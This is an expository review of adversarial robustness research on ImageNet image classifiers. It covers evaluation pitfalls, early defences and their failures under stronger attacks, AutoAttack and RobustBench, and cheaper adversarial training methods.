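Because of such accidents, subtracting a targeted attack's success rate from 100% also doesn't give the model's accuracy. If the target is "airliner" and the model's answer changes from "German shepherd" to "Doberman", the attack has failed but the model is still wrong. Athalye and colleagues report both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy.

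The objection about dog breeds is an objection to ImageNet's classes, since clean accuracy also counts mistaking one breed for another as an error. A researcher who considers these mistakes harmless could merge the breeds into one class, score clean and altered images by the same rule, and keep the untargeted attack. Switching to targeted attacks would stop counting confusions between breeds, but it would also miss serious mistakes that the chosen target doesn't reveal. Top-5 accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because five other canines can push the German shepherd label out of the top five, as in the table of made-up scores.

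### Choices that make results incomparable

The table shows how much the settings for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet have varied.

| Work | Budget | Steps | Images | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 20 | all 50,000 | any, or least likely |
| Athalye and colleagues | 8/255 | 100 to 10,000 | 1,000 at random | random |
| Kannan and colleagues | up to 16/255 | up to 10 | validation set | random or least likely |
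| Zhang and colleagues | 16/255 | 20 or 200 | 1,000 from a competition | any, or a chosen one |
| Croce and colleagues | 4/255 | set by AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks | 5,000, fixed | any |

Kurakin and colleagues tried attack budgets up to 128/255, at which FGSM made images unrecognisable to people. They limited later experiments to 16/255 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. The usual budget is now 4/255. A model with 30% accuracy at 16/255 has at least 30% at 4/255, but a model with 30% at the smaller budget may have 0% at the larger one. ℓ2 figures are harder to compare because papers scale them differently: Zhang and Wu give the plain distance, Athalye and colleagues an average per pixel, and Tursynbek and colleagues a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm.

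**Resolution.** Several early studies used Inception v3, which takes 299×299-pixel images. These have 1.8 times as many pixels as 224×224 images. Croce and colleagues treat input size as part of a model's design and apply the same 4/255 limit to all models, but acknowledge that attacks at different input sizes are not fully comparable. They also found that clean accuracy on 5,000 images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points between versions of the same software, probably because of small differences in resizing.

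Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most ten steps, each changing a colour value by at most 2/255, or two levels, so an attack could move a value by at most 20 levels. A budget of 16/255 allows changes of up to 16 levels in either direction, a range of 32, so an attack that starts near one end of the range cannot reach the other. Athalye and colleagues ran their attack until further steps made no difference, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

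Many papers on transferred attacks use a set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images from a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. Others use their own samples from the validation set. Scores on different sets can differ because of sampling error and because one set has easier photographs.

**Images misclassified from the start.** Robust accuracy counts these as wrong, but many papers leave them out and report how often the attack succeeds on the rest. The two figures are related by

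$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

if the success rate covers every correctly classified image and counts any wrong answer as a success. Croce and colleagues list a ResNet-18 with 52.9% clean and 25.3% robust accuracy. The attacks thus succeeded on 52% of the images it had classified correctly, and a paper that left out the others would report that 48% survived, almost twice the robust accuracy.

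Comparisons between networks often use only images that all of them classify correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues applied this rule to seven networks, which left 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images. Images that even AlexNet classifies correctly are probably easier than average and harder to attack. *Fast LapSum* (2026), which tests attacks that change a fixed number of pixels, likewise uses 1,000 validation images that both of its models classify correctly. It also rounds each altered image to whole colour levels before checking the model's prediction, since rounding can undo a very small change.

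### Why results on smaller images did not carry over

Researchers first tested most defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which require far less computation than ImageNet. An MNIST digit consists of 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 photograph of 3,072, and a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image of 150,528. Both smaller sets have ten classes, distinct enough that Kurakin and colleagues considered untargeted attacks sufficient for them.

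Kannan and colleagues applied PGD adversarial training, mixed with clean images, to three datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 98.5% | 93.2% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 96.9% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | up to 16/255 | not given | 3.9% |

MNIST has by far the largest budget and the highest accuracy. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo most changes of 76.5 levels by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer. This does not work on photographs. The ImageNet accuracy was measured under targeted attacks, and untargeted ones might have reduced it further. These 2018 results do not show what adversarial training can achieve now, but they show why 93% accuracy under attack on MNIST was not evidence of robustness on photographs.

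Each ImageNet image also has 999 wrong classes, many of them similar to the correct one, compared with nine in a ten-class dataset. Under attack, a defended model must still score the correct class above all the others.

The computation required kept researchers from finding this out sooner. Kannan and colleagues needed 53 graphics processors for about six days to do adversarial training on ImageNet. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, only two came with claims about ImageNet.

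Testing also takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues needed 1.6 hours on one graphics processor to attack the small ResNet-18 on 5,000 images. At that rate, the full validation set would take about 16 hours. Larger networks take longer. More robust networks do too, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it finds a change that makes the network misclassify it.

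## Early defences and how their scores fell

From 2016 to 2018, researchers proposed several defences for ImageNet networks and reported accuracies above 70% on attacked images for some of them. Stronger attacks soon brought most of these figures close to zero, which is why a robust accuracy means little without details of the attack.

### One-step adversarial training

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training, previously used on small datasets, to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with altered copies. They made each copy by taking a single gradient step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. For each image, they chose a random limit on how much any pixel could change, up to 16 intensity levels, because networks trained with one fixed limit resisted only changes of that size.

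The table gives accuracy at a maximum perturbation of 16/255. The iterative attack targets the same least likely class but takes 20 steps of 1/255 each.

| Training | Clean, top-1 / top-5 | One-step attack, top-1 / top-5 | Iterative attack, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% / 94.0% | 29.5% / 57.2% | 0.7% / 4.4% |
| Adversarial | 77.6% / 93.8% | 73.9% / 91.4% | 1.5% / 5.5% |

Adversarial training helped greatly against the one-step attack but hardly at all against the iterative one, as was also the case at the smaller budget of 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on examples from the iterative attack, but this gave no robustness, and they suspected that robustness would require much larger networks.

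They still expected some protection against black-box attackers, because the defended network seemed to resist one-step attacks such as FGSM and to be vulnerable only to iterative ones, whose examples transferred badly. Among examples that fooled one undefended network, only 9% to 15% of those from the iterative attack also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% of those from FGSM.

### Label leaking

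In one experiment, a network trained and tested with FGSM scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, although true accuracy under attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% on images attacked with a budget of 16/255, and its top-5 accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.4%.

Kurakin and colleagues traced the result to FGSM's method, which uses the correct label to compute the change and, because it takes a single step, produces a simple, predictable pattern. For example, if the changes FGSM makes to photographs labelled "gibbon" tend to share a faint texture, a network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the texture and label the image "gibbon", even when the animal is hard to make out.

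They called this label leaking. They defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered using the correct label but misclassifies the same image altered without it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with attacks based on the least likely class, which does not depend on the label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their changes vary more.

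An older MNIST network had the same fault, but it leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 images. That was too few to push accuracy under attack above clean accuracy, so nobody had noticed. Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing with standard FGSM and suggested using the network's own prediction instead of the correct label.

### Why one-step training failed

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why the network resisted one step but not twenty. One-step training minimises the loss on the images $x_{\text{step}}$ that the one-step attack produces, and a network can achieve a low loss in two ways:

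$$L(x_{\text{step}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x_{\text{step}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

Training rewards two outcomes equally. In the first (left), the network is robust and no permitted change does much harm. In the second (right), harmful changes exist, but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to them.

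To find out which had happened, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after a strong iterative attack on 1,000 images. One step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The trained network's loss curved so sharply around the images that the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction. The loss was not simply flat there, because the network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

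If so, moving a little way from the original image before computing the gradient should help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step and the other half for a gradient step. This lowered the trained network's top-1 accuracy to 35.2%, compared with 73.4% under the plain one-step attack. Two gradient steps lowered it to 41.7%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

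The hoped-for protection against black-box attackers was also weak. One-step examples built on a different network, Inception v4, reduced the trained network's accuracy to 63.7%, almost ten points lower than its accuracy under the same attack with full access to the network.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which makes some of the training examples using other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples, because its gradients are not used to make them.

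The table gives accuracy with a budget of about 16 levels. The black-box columns show accuracy under the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks, built on networks that played no part in the training.

| Network | Training | Clean, top-1 | White-box, one step, top-1 | Black-box, top-1 | Black-box, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
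| Inception v3 | Ensemble | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% | 89.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 88.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 92.1% |

Ensemble training improved both networks' black-box accuracy by more than seven points over one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues claimed only this improvement, and they found that an iterative attack with full access still defeated the networks.

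Even the black-box figures depended on which networks the attackers used to build their examples. In 2018 Kannan and colleagues built examples on a network they had trained against multi-step attacks, and the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspected that examples from such networks transfer better, and the original tests had included no such examples.

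A competition at the 2017 NIPS conference also tested the method. Teams submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's parameters, and a defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 led the first round with 95.3% on test images that the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the top final entries built on it.

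The winner of the final round, which used a network to remove adversarial noise, averaged 95.3%, but one of the attacks reduced its score to 11.8%. Another entry, which altered images at random before passing them to the released network, never fell below 53.6%, a difference not visible in the average scores. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* later reported that a white-box attack with a budget of only 2/255 reduced the winning team's denoising defence from 75% to 0%.

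### Transforming the image before classification

Other researchers left the network's resistance alone and tried to remove the perturbation from the image. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of doing this:

- **Cropping and rescaling** cuts 30 small squares from the image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions.
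- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds every colour value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail, as it does in ordinary photo files.
- **Total variance minimisation** keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits them.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a store of a million patches of clean photographs. For each patch, it picks at random from the ten closest matches.

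They retrained ResNet-50 on images processed in the same way. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of three of the resulting defences, with the ensemble-trained network for comparison. On average, the change to an image had an ℓ2 norm equal to 6% of the image's own.

| Attack | Cropping | Variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
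| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| C&W | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison favours the transformations, which appear far better against every attack except FGSM. The attacker knew everything about the ensemble-trained network. For the three transformations, the attacker had the network's parameters but did not know that the image would be transformed first. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this advantage, but argued that variance minimisation and quilting would be hard to attack even for someone who knew about them, because both involve randomness and lack a usable gradient.

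Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel square and fills the rest with black. If $r$ is the new size, there are $332 - r$ possible positions in each direction, so the number of patterns is

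$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

The defence needs no retraining and hardly affects clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested it on images that all their networks had classified correctly, using 500 for the strongest attack and 5,000 for the rest. These are the results for Inception v3:

| What the attacker does | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the network without the random step | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
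| Attacks one fixed pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Attacks 21 fixed patterns together | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2018) called the attack on 21 resizing and padding patterns "very strong" and described an attack on all 12,528 as "computationally impossible". Combined with the ensemble-trained network, the defence came second in the NIPS contest, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records.

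The accuracies above 96% overstate how well the defence works, because DeepFool and C&W move an image only just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can move it back across. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, the image could move by only a single pixel, which left four possible positions. DeepFool attacked three of them together, and the network still scored 97.2% at the fourth. They took this as evidence that padding works, but it is also evidence that the attack was fragile, since an attacker who expects the image to move would make a slightly larger change.

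### Hidden and random gradients

If a defence makes the gradient useless, an attack such as PGD fails, whether or not harmful changes exist.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, so that all values from 96 to 127 become the same. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero and PGD doesn't change it. Changing a value from 127 to 128, however, moves the rounded value by a whole level, about 36 on the original scale. An attacker could use many such jumps to fool the network, but PGD can't find them from the gradient.

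When a defence resizes images randomly, the attacker can compute a gradient for one resizing pattern, but the defence will use another when it classifies the image. A change that fools the classifier under one pattern may fail under the next, even if other changes would work for nearly all patterns.

Athalye and colleagues named this effect obfuscated gradients. They also described a third form, in which a defence passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

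They found a way round each form. If a transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker can apply it as normal but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximately right because the processed image resembles the original, and over many steps the errors do little harm. If a transformation is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random patterns at each step, which favours changes that work for most patterns. A fresh sample at each step is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to use all 12,528 patterns at once.

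Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random wrong class as its target. Accuracy fell to 0% for both defences, and every image was classified as its target. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, Athalye's group used the smallest budget in Guo's paper, at which the best defences had kept more than 60% accuracy. Against random resizing, a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times it was tested on the image.

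*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* reached nearly the same result without using the network's gradients at all. Its attack measures the loss at two points on opposite sides of the image and estimates the slope from the difference:

$$g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Here $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value, and δ sets the distance between the two points. Averaging over many random $v$ gives a usable direction. Because the two points are apart, the estimate picks up jumps that an ordinary gradient misses. With a budget of only 2/255, this kind of attack reduced the score of Guo and colleagues' defence from 15% to 0% and that of Xie and colleagues' from 36% to below 1%. Two quite different methods agree, so neither result is likely to come from a quirk of one attack.

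The re-evaluation did not strictly refute all of Guo and colleagues' figures, since those assumed an attacker who did not know about the transformation. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may hold up better if the attacker lacks the exact details. But Carlini and colleagues regard resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a small, easily replaced secret. A defence may therefore keep fresh random numbers secret, but it should still work against an attacker who knows that it uses quilting.

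Other defences failed too. Seven of the nine in Athalye and colleagues' study relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, whose claims held up, were forms of adversarial training tested on the small images of CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues then tried to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training tells the network that a photograph and its altered copy belong to the same class, but not that they are the same photograph. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the network's scores for the two differ:

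$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i;\theta) - f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta) \big\|_2^2$$

$J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $f$ gives the logits, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered copy of image $x_i$, $m$ is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 9, 3 and 1 for a photograph, and 6, 5 and 1 for its altered copy. The first class has the highest logit both times, but its lead has shrunk from 6 to 1. The penalty for this pair is 3² + 2² + 0² = 13, which training reduces by pushing the two sets of logits together.

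Kannan and colleagues reported the following white-box accuracies, for budgets of up to 16/255:

| Training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD adversarial training | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

Logit pairing appeared to multiply the best earlier top-1 accuracy by seven, at the cost of lowering clean accuracy to 72%. Under black-box attack, it did no better than the ensemble-trained network:

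| Training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 36.5% | 62.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 46.7% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 47.1% | 74.3% |

In the white-box table, two of the older defences rank in opposite order on top-1 and top-5 accuracy. One-step training has the higher top-1 accuracy (1.5% versus 1.3%), but ensemble training has the higher top-5 accuracy (6.5% versus 5.5%). In the early ImageNet competitions, the entries ranked the same on both measures.

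The choice of attack could explain the reversal. The figures for ordinary and one-step training are the same as those Kurakin and colleagues published in 2016, so Kannan and colleagues may have copied them instead of running their own attacks. Scores can vary a lot with the attack. At a budget of 2/255, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step-trained network had 29.1% top-1 and 56.9% top-5 accuracy under a targeted iterative attack, and 30.0% and 44.3% under an untargeted one. The targeted attack reduced top-1 accuracy slightly more than the untargeted attack did, but reduced top-5 accuracy much less.

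### More steps, lower accuracy

Kannan and colleagues had used only targeted attacks of at most ten steps. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan's team had released with its code. Raising the PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the network's accuracy was 0.6%, and 98.6% of the images ended up in the attacker's target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

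Plots of the loss around individual images suggested that ten steps had been too few because logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier and lower close to the original image. PGD therefore took longer to find a harmful change, but it still found one in nearly every case. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that a network is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

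Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network, but replied privately that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released and were investigating. Engstrom and colleagues had tested a residual network, whereas the 27.9% came from an Inception v3, so the 0.6% does not directly disprove it. But nobody else could check the 27.9% without the original networks, and it was measured with ten-step attacks, which are weak evidence of robustness.

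In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the network Engstrom and colleagues tested had used altered images only in the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training on a half-and-half mix of clean and altered images. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several combinations on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. They also tested another network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The table gives top-1 accuracy on 1,000 images under targeted PGD at 16/255. The 400-step attacks also moved each colour value by four levels per step instead of two.

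| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Released logit-pairing network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial images, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

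The released network performs best of the six against the ten-step attack, but against the strongest attack it performs worse than every network trained on adversarial images. A weak attack can therefore rank defences in the wrong order.

When half the training images were adversarial, adding pairing raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points, though Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this gain was real or came from a loss that was harder for attacks to search. Training entirely on adversarial images, without pairing, did better still. Adding pairing to that training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

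Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under the default attack. When Mosbach and colleagues adjusted the step size and started PGD from 10,000 random points per image, its accuracy fell to 5.0%, and accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%.

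### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed results that should make a researcher suspect that the attack was weak before crediting the defence. Each result contradicts something that must hold for a sufficiently strong attack. The table applies this reasoning to the defences above and adds warning signs from label leaking and logit pairing.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a weak attack | Example |
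|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | The attacker could leave the image alone | 87.0% against 76.6% after training with FGSM |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | It includes every change that a smaller one allows | One-step training: 73.5% at 2/255, 73.9% at 16/255 |
| One step does more damage than many | An iterative attack should find changes at least as harmful | Variance minimisation: 31.4% under FGSM, 41.0% under iterative FGSM |
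| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples | One-step training: 59.2% black-box, 73.4% white-box |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The attack had not finished | Released logit-pairing network: 31.8%, then 10.0%, then 3.6% |

Athalye and colleagues suggest two further checks. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker could replace the photograph with another image. If a gradient attack finds no adversarial example within a given limit, trying 100,000 or more random changes within that limit shouldn't find one either.

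Several of these signs were visible in the papers that proposed the defences. Kurakin and colleagues reported the nearly constant accuracies at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and Guo and colleagues' table shows that FGSM was more effective than its iterative version. But Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass all these checks and still be weak.

The checks are therefore no substitute for an adaptive attack, which is designed to break a specific defence using full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues, including Kurakin, Goodfellow and several of the attackers, consider such attacks the most important part of any paper on a defence. They argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against older defences. They advise anyone who has built a defence to ask why existing attacks might fail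 against it, and then to try as hard as possible to make one succeed.

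## Standard attacks, public rankings and adversarial training since 2019

By 2020, so many defences had failed under stronger attacks that a published robustness figure was unreliable until someone else had tested it. Researchers responded by creating a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack and a public ranking based on it called RobustBench. When attacks can change each colour value by up to 4/255, the highest ImageNet accuracy in the ranking is 59.7%, about twice the 29.2% of a widely used network from 2019. Nearly all the leading models use adversarial training.

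### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a test that doesn't need to be adjusted to each defence. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate their models' robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, including two improved versions of PGD.

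Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, and its result depends heavily on that choice. The loss also tends to stop rising after a few steps, so a longer run may add nothing. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows:

1. The first step size is 2ε. With a budget of 4/255, one step can move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.
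2. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it has found no new highest loss since the last check and did not halve it then.
4. After halving, it returns to the altered image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

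The first of the four attacks is APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. This loss works poorly when a network is very confident. Suppose the three highest logits are 9, 7 and 4, with the correct class first, and all the others are far lower. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.88. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change the network's answers, but the probability would be so close to 1 that the computer would round the gradient to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

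The second attack, also a form of APGD, therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4, whether or not the logits are multiplied by 100. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit. The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. For example, one CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with DLR.

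AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs the attack nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This is a stricter test than attacking one random class, because it targets the likeliest wrong classes and any wrong answer counts as a success. On an ImageNet network, accuracy was 32.0% after the untargeted attack with five random starts and 27.7% after the nine targeted runs.

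The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat. The original version considers every rival class at each step, which takes too much memory with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack again uses nine target classes.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square areas of the image and keeps those that help the attack, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on photographs, but it can fool a network whose gradients mislead the other attacks. On one such CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, FAB left accuracy unchanged, the two APGD attacks reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

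AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives Croce and Hein's results on 1,000 images for two ImageNet networks from the Robustness software library, one trained against ℓ∞ changes and the other against ℓ2 changes.

| Attack | ℓ∞ network, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2 network, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 27.7% | 28.3% |
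| FAB, targeted | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| All four | 27.6% | 28.3% |
| Figure from the developers | 33.4% | 35.1% |

On the ℓ∞ network, the other three attacks together succeeded on only one image in 1,000 that targeted DLR had missed. Combining the attacks matters more on other networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 29.7% under targeted DLR and 29.1% under FAB, but 26.9% under all four attacks together, because they succeeded on different images.

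Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points, and one fell from 64.3% to 0%. Only two of the 49 were ImageNet models, so most of the evidence for AutoAttack's reliability comes from small images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

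### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench so that models from different papers could be compared on the same test. For ImageNet, they run AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and report top-1 accuracy on a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images. Anyone who submits a model must describe it in a public paper and share its parameters with the organisers, who run the test themselves.

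Random choices within AutoAttack hardly affect the score. In four repeated tests of a ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 0.01 points. The choice of images matters far more, since a score near 50% measured on 5,000 images has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are zero for most images, for example because they round the pixel values. Attackers have to design a substitute gradient for each such defence.
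- Models with random steps. Besides disrupting the attacker's gradients, these may give the same image a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, such as searching for a cleaner version of it. Computing a gradient through that search is difficult or very expensive.

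These rules would exclude several early ImageNet defences, including image quilting and random resizing. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably.

One objection is that the rules favour adversarial training, which produces an ordinary network with ordinary gradients. A defence that cleans each image by a lengthy search cannot enter, however well it works, so researchers who want a place in the ranking have a reason to avoid such defences. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but argue that a ranking without these restrictions would be worse because it would fill up with overestimated scores. They promise to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded defences. The three restrictions were still in place in 2026.

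Their reply justifies the rules as a way of measuring, but first place in RobustBench still means only that a model is the best of those a standard attack can test. The rules also allow alternatives to adversarial training. The model in 13th place, at 53.8%, is a large transformer from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). It was trained on unaltered photographs, with a penalty on large gradients with respect to the pixels.

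AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that satisfy the rules. The CIFAR-10 network on which Square Attack did best had 18.5% accuracy under the full set of attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added a warning to the software, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. They also invite other researchers to attack the listed models, and they publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

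### More computation, then less

In 2019, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues) reported the first large gain on ImageNet since adversarial logit pairing. The researchers added blocks that smooth the internal features of a 152-layer network, and trained the network against 30-step PGD. At a budget of 16/255, the network kept 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack, compared with the 27.9% reported for logit pairing. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy was still 42.6%.

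Most of this gain came from the training, since the same network without the smoothing blocks scored 52.5% under the ten-step attack. The result supports Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that multi-step adversarial training needs large networks. The scores are not comparable with RobustBench's, because the attacks used a budget four times as large and were aimed at random classes.

Few research groups had enough computing power for such training, so others looked for ways to reduce the computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) computes the gradients for both the network's parameters and the image's pixels in a single backward pass. The method uses them to update the network and the altered image together, and repeats this several times on the same batch.

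*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to training with FGSM but started each attack from a random point within the budget. This makes it harder for the network to learn the misleading gradients that had made one-step training fail. Training can still fail in the same way, so Wong and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD during training. They trained an ImageNet network with 43% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for the earlier "free" method.

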